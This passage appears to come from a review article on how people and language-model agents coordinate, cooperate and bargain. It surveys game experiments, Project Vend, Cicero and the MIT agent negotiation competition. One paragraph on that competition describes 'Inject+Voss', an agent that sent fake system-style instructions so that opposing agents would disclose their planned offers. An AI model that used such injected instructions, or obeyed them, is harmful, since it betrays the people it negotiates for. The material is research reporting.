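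Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that customers persuaded Claudius, an AI shopkeeper, to hand out numerous discount codes, and that it then let many other people use those codes to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave away some goods, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered Anthropic staff 25% off even though they made up almost all its customers, Claudius agreed that this was an excellent point, but it did not reliably learn from such mistakes. The December 2025 follow-up, *Project Vend: Phase two*, adds that "mischievous" employees had goaded it into selling products, especially tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

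Qian and colleagues, whose people and models traded in separate groups, had suggested that people might exploit models that give way easily, and Claudius's customers did. Fu and colleagues' participants in Osaka could only propose a division or respond to one, and GPT-5.4 kept no memory of a partner after the round ended. Claudius's customers could also give reasons, invent a special case, point to a discount someone else had received, and reopen a price after the shop had quoted it. An experiment that restricts players to numbers would not capture these tactics, even over many rounds.

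However, the shop had no human shopkeeper for comparison. A new employee selling snacks to colleagues all day might also have given many discounts. The customers worked for an AI company, and some were clearly more interested in finding out what Claudius would fall for than in saving money. Their employer bore the losses, so they had little reason to worry about hurting anyone. Bad pricing also cost the shop money without any bargaining. For example, Claudius kept charging $3.00 for a Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, even after a customer pointed this out.

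In the laboratory experiment, the rules were the same whether people faced a person or GPT-5.4, so Fu and colleagues could attribute a difference of a few points to the partner. They could also compare each choice with the one that would have earned the most. But they acknowledge that they gave GPT-5.4 no goal beyond the rules of the game and no instructions on strategy, whereas a company would design its negotiator to protect its margins.

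The second phase of the shop suggests that such design can help. According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's video about the project on the site Learning Library, Anthropic added a supervising agent called Seymour Cash, which kept the other agents on task, and the shop became modestly profitable. Another unofficial summary, also titled *Project Vend*, reports that Anthropic also replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0. Because the model and the management changed together, and customers may have tired of haggling, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from better resistance to it. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, a later experiment with its San Francisco staff, models haggled on behalf of both the buyer and the seller.

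## Can people and language models coordinate when they want the same thing?

People and language models can coordinate, but in most experiments so far the setup made it easier. In fast cooking games, a conventional program carried out the model's moves, and in shared office work the task belonged to the person. When GPT-4 had to settle on a plan with an equal partner in a very simple game, it stuck to its own preferred option. Some later models coordinate much better, but the evidence comes from games without people.

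### How coordination fails without a conflict

Suppose two friends want to meet for lunch but cannot reach each other. Each can go to the café or the park, and each gets 10 points if they meet and nothing if they don't:

| | B goes to the café | B goes to the park |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to the café | 10 each | 0 each |
| A goes to the park | 0 each | 10 each |

Two friends who want to meet may have to choose between two equally good places without talking to each other. They want the same thing, but if both choose at random, they miss each other half the time. People often solve such problems by picking whatever stands out, an idea that *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the economist Thomas Schelling. This works only if the same thing stands out to both players. In Dvorak and colleagues' game with five planets, most people chose Earth, but ChatGPT rarely did.

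A small difference in taste makes the problem harder. Suppose A gets 10 points for meeting at the café and 7 for meeting at the park, while B gets 7 at the café and 10 at the park. Economists call this game the Battle of the Sexes, after a story about a couple choosing between football and ballet. It is a mixed-motive game, but missing each other is the worst result for both, so the main difficulty is still choosing the same place.

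If A goes to the café with probability p, B can expect 7p points there and 10(1 − p) at the park. B is indifferent when

7p = 10(1 − p), or p = 10/17.

By the same reasoning, B goes to the park with probability 10/17. Two players who randomise in this way meet only

2 × (10/17) × (7/17) ≈ 48%

of the time and earn about 4.1 points each. Either would do better by always giving way, which earns 7 if the other player always insists. If they play repeatedly, they can take turns and average 8.5 each, as people often do.

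### GPT-4 in the Battle of the Sexes

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) used these payoffs in ten-round games. Five language models, of which GPT-4 was the strongest overall, played one another and several scripted opponents. One script alternated between the two options, as people tend to do, starting with the one GPT-4 preferred. GPT-4 chose its preferred option in every round, so the two matched only half the time. GPT-4 earned 50 points and the script 35. If GPT-4 had taken turns too, each would have earned 85.

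GPT-4 did the same when the researchers changed the option labels, the payoffs and the cover story. When they also asked it to predict its partner's next move, it predicted correctly from round 5 onwards but didn't act on its predictions. When they presented the game as one between two other players, it predicted correctly from round 3.

Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the other player's move before choosing its own, which they call social chain-of-thought prompting. GPT-4 then began alternating between the two players' favourites from round 5, and its rate of matching the scripted player rose from 50% to 80%. Two copies of GPT-4 with this prompt matched in every round, but always on the same player's favourite, so one earned 100 points and the other 70.

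The researchers then recruited 195 people online to play ten rounds each of the Battle of the Sexes and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Participants knew that their partner might be a person or an artificial agent, but it was always GPT-4. In one group, GPT-4 predicted the participant's move before choosing its own, and in the other it chose directly.

In the Battle of the Sexes, participants scored higher with the version that predicted first, apparently by about 0.74 points a round (95% interval 0.32 to 1.15). The players also matched more often. If the published estimate is a difference in log-odds, the increase is equivalent to a matching rate rising from 50% to about 58%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but participants' scores barely changed.

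Participants were also more likely to think that the version that predicted first was human. Akata and colleagues report a regression estimate of 0.54 for this difference, but they do not say in the text how many people guessed "human". If the estimate is in log-odds, it would raise the share who guessed "human" from, for example, 40% to 53%. The printed 95% interval, 0.05 to 0.42, is probably a misprint, because it does not contain the estimate and is identical to the interval for cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

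The evidence on guesses is also weaker than it looks. The test statistic, z = 8.31, is about what one would get by counting each guess ten times, once for every round of the game. Counting each guess once would give a z of about 2.7, which is still significant.

No two people played each other in this experiment, so it cannot show whether people coordinate as well with GPT-4 as with another person. Participants were also partly responsible for the missed rounds. Someone facing a stubborn partner earns 7 points by giving way and nothing by holding out, so some participants probably gave up points because they didn't want to let their partner get its way every time.

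### Later models

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still uses GPT-4's failure to take turns to illustrate how models behave in coordination games, although GPT-4 is now several generations old. By 2025, results already depended on the model. In repeated Battle of the Sexes games in *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended up coordinating almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

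Letting models exchange messages did not reliably help them coordinate. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025), GPT-4o, playing without messages, improved from almost complete mismatch to moderate coordination over the rounds. Messages did help consistently in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using Akata and colleagues' payoffs and style of prompt. The models' coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%. Their cooperation rates in social dilemmas such as the Prisoner's Dilemma varied far more, from 1.5% to 71.5%.

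The coordination rates suggest that complete stubbornness has become less common, but they don't show whether these models take turns. The rates combine results from six games, including matching pennies, in which one player wins only if the choices differ. The nine most advanced models played only against scripts, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent.

More reasoning may make coordination harder. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Llama and Qwen models coordinated less well when they reasoned before choosing, because one player began to press for its own preference.

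### Cooking together against the clock

In Overcooked, the shared-score cooking game from Carroll and colleagues' experiment, the main problem for a language model is response time. Players act about three times a second, but a large model can take several seconds to answer.

In *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) built an agent with three components. GPT-3.5 interpreted the human partner's requests and replied to them. Llama 2, a smaller and faster model, chose the next step, such as chopping a tomato. An ordinary script then moved the agent's character around the kitchen.

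Sixty volunteers, 15 on each of four maps, played with this agent and with two simpler versions, one that used only GPT-3.5 and one that used only Llama 2. The table shows the average scores. Each completed order was worth 15 to 20 points.

| Map | GPT-3.5 only | Llama 2 only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 80.9 | 92.5 | 114.4 |
| Partition | 33.0 | 57.7 | 100.3 |
| Bottleneck | 102.4 | 103.8 | 130.3 |
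| Quick | 60.8 | 71.2 | 117.2 |

After a request, the combined agent took 1.07 seconds to choose its next step, compared with 2.30 seconds for Llama 2 alone and 4.16 for GPT-3.5 alone. In tests with a passive human partner, the GPT-3.5 agent often overcooked dishes because it reacted too late. The Llama 2 agent was quicker but did not detect when it had finished a request, and it kept making a soup that was no longer on the order list. The combined agent avoided both problems, and volunteers preferred it.

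The Partition map gives the best evidence of coordination because it separates the players completely, so neither can finish an order alone. On other maps, a fast agent can raise the score by doing most of the cooking. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) describes this problem in its Overcooked study, where the AI agent could complete most of the task by itself. The scores of human-AI pairs stayed level even as people learned to deliver a larger share of the dishes. Pairs of people had to work out a shared strategy, and their scores rose as they did.

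Liu and colleagues' volunteers could tell the agent what to do. In *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed DPT-Agent to work without instructions. A rule-based program keeps the character moving while a language model reviews the game in the background. The model infers what its partner is trying to do, draws lessons from the score and rewrites some of the program's rules.

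Of the 71 students recruited, 68 provided valid data. Each student played two games with each of four agents on a single map. All four agents used GPT-4o-mini and a fast rule-based program. One followed ReAct and another Reflexion, which are established methods for having a model reason about its actions and learn from feedback. A third was DPT-Agent without the part that infers the partner's intentions.

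| Agent | Average score, map 1 (36 people) | Average score, map 2 (32 people) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 99.0 | 115.0 |
| Reflexion | 97.8 | 119.7 |
| DPT-Agent without partner inference | 103.2 | 152.0 |
| Full DPT-Agent | 111.5 | 160.6 |

DPT-Agent had a clear advantage on the second map. Zhang and colleagues also call the gain from inferring the partner's intentions significant, but it was only eight or nine points on each map, and the average scores had standard errors of five to eight points. On the second map, students ranked the version without partner inference higher. The researchers suggest that people may like a partner that does more of the work.

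Speed mattered more than ability. With scripted partners, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting scored 55 in DPT-Agent but −43 under ReAct, where late orders lost points. But no student played with the rule-based program alone, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that DPT-Agent does not consistently outperform that program. Their experiment shows that the combination can work with people, but not how much the language model contributes.

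In two 2026 experiments, people played Overcooked with agents trained for the game rather than with language models. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, 40 people generally scored lower with the agents than the agents scored with each other, which the paper attributes to people's varying experience with the game. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* had 73 people play with several types of agent and asked them after each game whether the agent had adapted to them or got in their way.

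### Better models are not always faster

Research from late 2026 suggests that models can still be slow even when they coordinate as successfully as people. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) compares people and models in a timed card game. Some language models played more cards successfully than people did in the most efficient human games, and finished sooner. But these models played in simulated time, which did not count the seconds they spent computing. Computer-use agents, which operate a screen as a person would, played in real time. They could match people's success rate but took much longer.

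Delay may also harm cooperation more than other kinds of play. *ROAR* (2026) tested vision-capable models in a shooting game with no human players. Every model's average score fell when the game no longer waited for its decisions, and the fall was largest in the cooperative level. A late decision often responds to a situation that has already changed, and in a team that situation includes what the partner is doing.

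Designers can reduce delay by choosing a smaller model. Partly for this reason, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 nano to control a robot working with people in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026). Results from such experiments may therefore understate how well the strongest models can reason about a partner, but those models may be too slow for people to use in real time.

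### Agreeing on a plan at work

Office work usually allows more time, but the partners still have to divide the tasks and keep track of each other's changes. Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) built *Collaborative Gym*, a shared workspace in which a person and a language-model agent can each edit and send messages at any time. The system notifies the agent when the person changes something. The tasks were planning a trip, writing the related-work section of a paper, and analysing a table of data.

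Real users preferred the best collaborative agent's results to those of an agent working alone in 86% of comparisons for travel plans, 74% for data analysis and 66% for related-work sections. But the teams often coordinated badly, with communication failures in 65% of cases and failures of situational awareness, such as losing track of the state of the work, in 40%.

Their simulations show that poor coordination can keep work from being finished. GPT-4o delivered a travel plan within the step limit in 75% of cases when it worked with a simulated user, compared with 87% when it worked alone. The plans it delivered with the user scored higher, at 0.64 out of 1 compared with 0.59. In data analysis, both the delivery rate and the quality were lower when it worked with the user. The simulated user was also GPT-4o, so these were coordination failures between two models. All the models in the study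 date from 2024, and newer ones may well communicate better.

Liu and colleagues also found misunderstandings in the kitchen when they tested requests such as "Chop 1 more", which depend on an earlier request. Their combined agent handled all the requests that stated a quantity outright, but only 70% of these ambiguous ones. GPT-3.5 alone also handled 70% of the ambiguous requests but took longer, while Llama 2 alone handled 30%. The stronger model was better at interpreting ambiguous requests, but none of the agents could reliably tell what the person meant by them.

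Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with another person or an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's report. The agent could write and edit text, choose or generate images and send messages, but only a person could submit an advertisement. According to the October 2026 version of the paper, people with an AI partner did more directing and less of the writing:

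- They sent 56% more messages than people with a human partner.
- The share of messages about the content or process of the work, such as instructions and plans, was 24% higher in human-AI teams. The share of social and emotional messages was 23% higher in human teams.
- Human-AI teams made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and delegated 17% more work to the partner.

People who recognised that their partner was an AI kept their messages more focused on the task. Human teams that had more personal conversation were more productive, while human-AI teams that sent more task-oriented messages made better advertisements. The researchers randomised only the type of partner, not the style of conversation, so the better advertisements may have come from more capable participants who also gave clearer instructions.

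### Following instructions and having an equal say

Giving instructions is an easy way to solve a coordination problem. If one of the two friends can send the message "café" and the other always obeys, they will meet every time. The one who obeys never has to predict what the other will do, propose a plan, object to one or decide when to give way. Good results with an obedient assistant are therefore weak evidence of how well a model would coordinate as an equal partner. In the 2020 agenda's terms, the assistant's problem is vertical and the friends' problem is horizontal.

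Most of the experiments with people are closer to the vertical kind. Liu and colleagues' agent carried out requests, and Ju and Aral's agent could not submit anything. Shao and colleagues' agent could act at any time, but it still helped users with their own trips and papers.

Shao and colleagues did measure how evenly the partners shared the initiative. If p_i is party i's share of the messages that direct the work or establish a common understanding, and there are N parties, their measure is

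H = −Σ_i p_i log_N(p_i),

or zero if either party takes no initiative at all. An equal split between two partners gives 1, and a 90–10 split gives 0.47. In the simulations, the basic collaborative agent scored between 0.10 and 0.42 with GPT-4o, depending on the task, and no more than 0.06 with GPT-4 Turbo. One side therefore did nearly all the leading.

Zhang and colleagues came closer to an equal partnership, since their agent received no instructions and had to adapt to what the student was doing. But the student and the agent saw the same kitchen and were working toward the same score. A harder test would give each side information the other lacks, as the study with the GPT-5.4 nano robot did by hiding the person's goal from the robot. It was a pilot with five graduate students, too few to show whether inferring the hidden goal made the robot a better partner.

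## What happens in larger groups, and when models act for people?

People in a mostly human group seem to contribute about as much when one member is called an AI as when all are called human, but they offer that member less when they can treat it differently from the others. In these experiments, the "AI" was a fixed script or another person, not a language model. In delegated games, language models bargain on people's behalf, but people's instructions strongly affect the results.

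### One AI member in a group of four

In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), 236 people played a ten-round public goods game online, in groups of three people and one computer-controlled player. Every member received 100 tokens a round. Each token put in the common pot earned the group 1.5 tokens but returned only 0.375 to its contributor.

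The computer-controlled player followed one of three rules: give everything, give nothing, or match the group's average contribution from the previous round. The researchers told some groups that this player was human and others that it was an AI. After each round, participants saw the group's total but not what each member had given.

Calling the fourth player an AI made almost no difference to how much participants gave. They gave an estimated 0.49 tokens less under that label, with a 90% interval from 3.92 less to 2.94 more. The fourth player's contribution rule had no significant effect either. Compared with groups whose fourth player gave everything, participants gave 2.8 tokens less when it matched the average and 1.1 more when it gave nothing. Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma afterwards was also similar under both labels.

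Mutzner and colleagues conclude that group behaviour, not the partner's label, predicts cooperation. Participants gave more after the others had given more, and more still if they had given a lot themselves in the previous round. But the researchers randomly assigned only the label and the fourth player's rule, neither of which had a significant effect, so the link with the group's earlier contributions is a correlation. The fourth player was also only one of four members, so even a complete free-rider was hard to notice in the total.

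### Does a null result show equivalence?

To show that two conditions are equivalent, researchers have to choose the smallest difference that would matter and then show that the true difference is probably smaller. Finding no significant difference is not enough. Researchers usually treat the chosen difference as a limit in each direction and run a one-sided test against each limit. Both tests are significant at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the limits.

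Mutzner and colleagues set the test's limits at 5 tokens in either direction, and their result passed. They had not preregistered the test, so they had not committed to these limits before collecting the data. Five tokens is 5% of the endowment, but about 12% of the typical contribution of 41 tokens.

The limits are also wide compared with the machine penalty in other experiments. Five tokens is about 0.24 standard deviations, whereas cooperation in Dvorak and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma fell by about 0.14 standard deviations. A penalty of 0.14 standard deviations would be about 3 tokens here, which is within the interval.

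The analysis probably makes the result look more precise than it is, for two reasons. The published regression allows for repeated choices by the same person but not for the influence that members of a group have on one another. It also holds each person's previous contribution constant, so it measures only the label's direct effect in each round. According to the same regression, 28% of any change in a person's contribution carries over to the next round. A direct effect of 3.92 tokens in every round would therefore build up to about

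3.92/(1 − 0.28) = 5.4 tokens,

slightly outside the limits.

About 19% of participants said they had doubted the description of their group. Without them, the regression's estimate of the advantage for the human label rose from 1.1 tokens to 3.1, still far from significant. The experiment is good evidence against a large penalty for having one AI member, but it doesn't rule out a small one.

### When every partner is called a machine

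A much larger public goods experiment, *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025), did find a penalty. It analysed 1,988 people in groups of four. The researchers told some participants that their three partners were people and others that all three were machines, described as "computer programs that make decisions". In fact, every player was human and no language model took part. Data collection ended on 23 November 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

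Participants received 20 tokens in each of 20 rounds, and the multiplier was 1.6. In the baseline condition they saw only the total contributed, while in the other four they saw what each member had given. In three of those four, they could also pay 4 tokens to give another member 12, to take 12 away, or to do either, depending on the condition. The table shows how many fewer tokens people contributed when they thought their partners were machines.

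| What participants could see or do | Machine penalty in tokens, out of 20 (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| See the total only | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See each contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 |
| See each contribution and reward | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| See each contribution and punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| See each contribution and do either | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions to supposed people as well as supposed machines, so the gap between the two remained. When both tools were available, Makovi and colleagues found no clear gap. Compared with having only one tool, having both raised contributions to supposed machines by 1.8 tokens (p = 0.025). Contributions to supposed people fell by 1 token, which was not statistically significant. If that fall was real, it accounted for about a third of the narrowing of the gap.

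Makovi and colleagues suggest that the threat of punishment stopped people from testing whether they could give less and still be rewarded. When only rewards were available, people who had just received two or three of them from supposed machines tended to give less in the next round, but those rewarded by supposed people did not. This difference disappeared when punishment was also possible, even though participants used only 2–4% of their opportunities to punish. The researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the data, so a new experiment would have to confirm it. They also recruited for different conditions on different days and treated this as random assignment.

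The number of machines could explain why one experiment found a penalty and the other did not. In some of Makovi and colleagues' baseline groups, participants who were told that only one or two of their partners were machines contributed as much as people in groups described as all human. When participants were told that three partners were machines, the penalty was 12–20% of the endowment. If each machine partner added a third of that, one AI member would reduce contributions by about 5% of the endowment, almost exactly the limit Mutzner and colleagues chose.

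A simpler explanation is that a public goods game gives people no way to single out one member. A participant who wants to give less to the AI must also give less to the other two people. Mutzner and colleagues think the anonymous totals also helped, because nobody could tell how much the AI had given.

### Bargaining in threes

People can single out an AI group member when they can choose whom to make a deal with. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people in the United States bargain in groups of three. Each round, the group had 12 points to divide, and any two players could agree on a division that left the third with nothing. Players could communicate only by selecting a division on a shared grid. Each point was worth £0.255 at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes.

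The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but all the players were human, and nobody knew their own label. The labels and group members stayed the same for ten rounds. The table shows results for groups with both labels.

| | Labelled Human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average earnings per round | £0.879 | £0.725 |
| Rounds in which the player was part of the deal | 88.2% | 83.5% |
| Average earnings when part of the deal | £0.996 | £0.873 |

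Players labelled AI earned about 18% less. They were left out more often, but most of the gap came from worse terms in the deals that included them. Average earnings are the chance of being included multiplied by the average payoff when included, so the gap has two parts:

0.859 × £0.123 + £0.935 × 0.047 ≈ £0.106 + £0.044 = £0.150.

The first part multiplies the average inclusion rate by the difference in terms, and accounts for 71% of the gap. The second multiplies the average payoff by the difference in inclusion, and accounts for the other 29%. (The total differs slightly from the £0.154 in the table because it weights every round equally instead of every person.)

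The difference was present from the opening offers. When players labelled Human faced one opponent of each kind, they offered 3.3 points to the Human and 2.4 to the AI. Players labelled AI made similar offers, 3.2 and 2.6, as expected, since they did not know they had that label. The gap did not clearly narrow over the ten rounds.

Players labelled AI were at a greater disadvantage in groups with two players labelled Human, where the gap was £0.223 a round, than in groups with two labelled AI, where it was £0.117. But groups in which everyone was labelled AI earned £0.768 per player, almost as much as the £0.805 earned in groups in which everyone was labelled Human. The label therefore seems to have affected how people divided the money more than whether they could reach a deal.

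Half the groups heard that an AI player might be an independent agent, and the other half that another participant might have delegated their decisions to an AI. Players labelled AI earned £0.160 less under the first description and £0.148 less under the second, so believing that the AI stood in for a person raised these players' earnings little, if at all. Similarly, offers in Fu and colleagues' bargaining game were no higher when GPT-5.4 had a human beneficiary.

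Godazgar and colleagues also tested whether the two descriptions were equivalent, using preregistered limits of 0.20 standard deviations. The test narrowly failed to show equivalence (p = 0.051), so delegation could still reduce the penalty somewhat. Because people played every role, the experiment can't show how a real AI delegate would do. A model that bargained better than its owner might offset the penalty.

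### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and their promises are not binding. Only one player can win outright, but players usually need allies to get far, so they cooperate in alliances that compete with each other.

In November 2022, Meta announced Cicero, an AI system that could play the full game of Diplomacy with people. A planning program chose its moves and predicted those of the other players, and a language model wrote messages to fit the plan. Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league and scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. They did not know that one of the players was a machine, so the games could not test whether people cooperate less with a player they know is a machine.

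Strong tactics can also win games, so a high score does not show that Cicero was good at cooperation. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan and colleagues tried to separate tactics from cooperation by studying new games between people and Cicero. They confirmed that Cicero could win most games but found that it had not mastered communication and persuasion. They argued that a system that had mastered these would keep its words consistent with its actions, discuss long-term strategy and alliances as well as immediate moves, and use communication to persuade, deceive and negotiate.

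Wongkamjan and colleagues judged that people were still ahead of AI in these skills. They studied a system built in 2022, long before today's models, so their judgement is weak evidence of how well current models would negotiate. The distinction between winning and persuading still applies to newer systems. If a strong planner chooses the moves, a good result may owe little to the language model, just as a fast rule-based program may have accounted for much of the success in the cooking games.

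### Models that bargain for people

The largest delegated game is a competition held at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in February 2025. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) asked people to write instructions for agents, which then negotiated with one another. Participants came from more than 40 countries, and the final analysis covers 180,098 negotiations.

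Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so the agents differed only in their instructions. Participants practised by having agents haggle over a used lamp, saw how their agents did in a preliminary round, and revised their prompts. In the final, the agents negotiated the price of a chair, where one side's gain was the other's loss. They also negotiated a rental contract and a job offer, which each involved several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on what mattered less to them.

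The competition scored agents on how much they won for themselves, how much value the two sides created together, how quickly they agreed, and what impression they left on the other agent. Participants could win prizes, including public recognition and access to negotiation training, but they did not receive the money their agents bargained over.

To measure the agents' style, the researchers had GPT-4.5 score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. They also scored dominance, which corresponds roughly to assertiveness. They then estimated how both were related to each outcome:

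outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error.

Warm agents reached deals significantly more often and left a better impression. In the negotiations with several issues, they also earned more points and created more value overall. But in negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned less than cold ones. Dominant agents earned more from the deals they made, but those deals created less value in total.

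These results are compatible because a failed negotiation earns nothing. Suppose a warm agent reaches a deal 80% of the time and earns 50 points per deal, while a cold one reaches a deal 60% of the time and earns 60 per deal. The warm agent averages 40 points per negotiation and the cold one 36. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents routinely walked away from one called "The Art of the Deal", which had been told that only winning mattered. "Therapist 2.0" did well by building rapport and then using what it had learned to get as much as it could.

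The advantage of warmth may depend on whether the other side can leave. The researchers told every agent that it could walk away. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. Participants also wrote their own instructions, so warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways, such as how carefully they were written. To isolate the effect of warmth, researchers would have to change only the warmth of otherwise identical instructions.

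Some of the most successful instructions would make little sense in a negotiation with a person. An agent called "Inject+Voss" sent messages that looked like system instructions and asked its opponent to list its planned offers from first to last, promising that it would not see the answers. Many agents revealed their limits. Inject+Voss was among the best at winning value for itself, but its opponents rated it poorly, which lowered its overall ranking. The instructions for the overall winner, NegoMate, told the agent to analyse its goals, priorities and walkaway point before each negotiation and to keep this reasoning hidden.

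The competition also included a mixed game, in which people negotiated with the agents. When Vaccaro and colleagues released the first version of the paper, 259 people had completed 1,550 such negotiations. People's ratings of the experience correlated with the agents' ratings (r = 0.54), which the researchers take as a sign that the findings about warmth extend to people. But the ratings don't measure whether people would make more deals with a warm agent or accept worse terms from it. The researchers estimated that they would need at least 100 negotiations per agent to rank the agents reliably, far more than they had.

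### How people's differences reach the bargaining table

In an experimental marketplace, Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) had people write prompts for agents that negotiated for them. Qian and colleagues, summarising the study, report that results varied more between agents than when people negotiated with each other directly, though one might expect results to become more alike if everyone delegates to similar models. They take this to mean that prompts carry the differences between the people who write them.

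One possible reason is that people who haggle in person can adjust to each other. Someone who starts with an extreme demand can soften it after seeing the other side's reaction, while an agent instructed to make the same demand may keep to it throughout. People may also differ more in how well they write prompts than in how well they bargain, in which case delegation would replace inequality in bargaining skill with greater inequality in prompt-writing skill.

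The 2020 agenda predicted that cooperation between two human-AI teams would move "down" to the machines. In these experiments the machines talked to each other, but people's choices still shaped the outcome. Researchers who describe a delegated game as purely a game between models therefore risk attributing to GPT-4o-mini a ruthlessness or warmth that a participant asked for. They may also overlook who gains and loses, since a person with a poorly instructed agent could be left with a bad deal.

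Participants in the MIT competition could learn from their results and rewrite their instructions between rounds, but they could not take offence at an offer, forgive a broken promise or change their minds during a negotiation. The competition was therefore not a mixed game either, and calling it "human-AI" would hide the absence of these reactions.

When only one side delegates, the person on the other side can still react to the model. Dvorak and colleagues tested this by letting ChatGPT decide for one player, and Godazgar and colleagues imitated it with labels. In both studies, people treated the represented player less generously. A competition in which everyone uses an agent cannot show this effect, because no person is there to react to the model.

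## Do findings from games between models carry over to people?

Some findings carry over, but games between models are an unreliable guide to what people will do. Talking before play raises cooperation between small language models, and also between people and GPT-5.2. In a communication task, however, people formed conventions with other people, and GPT-5 did so with other instances of GPT-5, but people and GPT-5 did not form them with each other.

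Researchers can mean three different things when they extend a model-only result to people, and each claim needs its own experiment:

| Claim | Experiment that would test it |
|---|---|
| Models behave like people | A side-by-side study |
| Models treat people as they treat other models | A game in which only the description of the model's partner changes |
| A mechanism that works among models works in mixed groups | A mixed game, with and without the mechanism |

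Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model could match human choices closely when it plays copies of itself and still play differently when its prompt describes the partner as a person.

### What models do when they play each other

*CoopEval* compares ways of sustaining cooperation among six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o. The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a price and gain by slightly undercutting the other. Every prompt told the model to maximise its own points. The researchers then added one of four mechanisms:

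- **Repetition:** the same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but see how the new partner has recently behaved.
- **Mediation:** players can hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public, such as "cooperate only if everyone has delegated to me".
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

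In *CoopEval*'s Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. A contract could make a lone defector give the cooperator 2 points. Whatever the other player did, cooperating would then earn 2 points and defecting would earn 1, so even a selfish player would cooperate.

The researchers rescaled the payoffs so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates:

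score = (payoff − payoff if all defect) / (payoff if all cooperate − payoff if all defect).

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with the histories of past partners too | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, with the partner's own history only | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

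The last column comes from a simulation in which successful models spread. At each of 1,000 steps, a model's share of the population changes roughly in proportion to

share × (its payoff − the average payoff).

Repetition worked much better than reputation, so cooperation largely broke down when partners kept changing. The models made poor use of reputation, and even cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no history yet. The rules do not explain this result, because the researchers prove that all four mechanisms can sustain full cooperation between rational players if further rounds are likely enough and, for reputation, players see enough history.

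In other games between models, cooperation fails or succeeds for the wrong reasons. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier work on shared resources, such as the 2024 simulation GovSim, as finding that groups of models overuse them. In the paper's own game, six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120 units, a catastrophe destroys everyone's savings with probability p.

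An equal split of the target costs each player 20 units and leaves 20. If nobody pays anything, each player keeps 40 units with probability 1 − p. Paying is therefore better for the group when

20 > 40(1 − p), or p > 1/2.

Four of the five models paid about an equal share at every positive level of risk, and four of the five paid even at zero risk, when paying could only lose money. Several models correctly identified which strategy had the higher expected payoff at each risk level but kept paying the same amount. Testing only at high risk would have made the models look like sensible cooperators.

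In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), pairs of small models played four games for ten rounds, with or without a one-sentence message before each choice. Messages reduced the rate at which players switched between their two options from 63.8% to 18.9%, and raised the rate of cooperative choices by 18 to 23 percentage points, depending on the game.

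### Do models behave like people?

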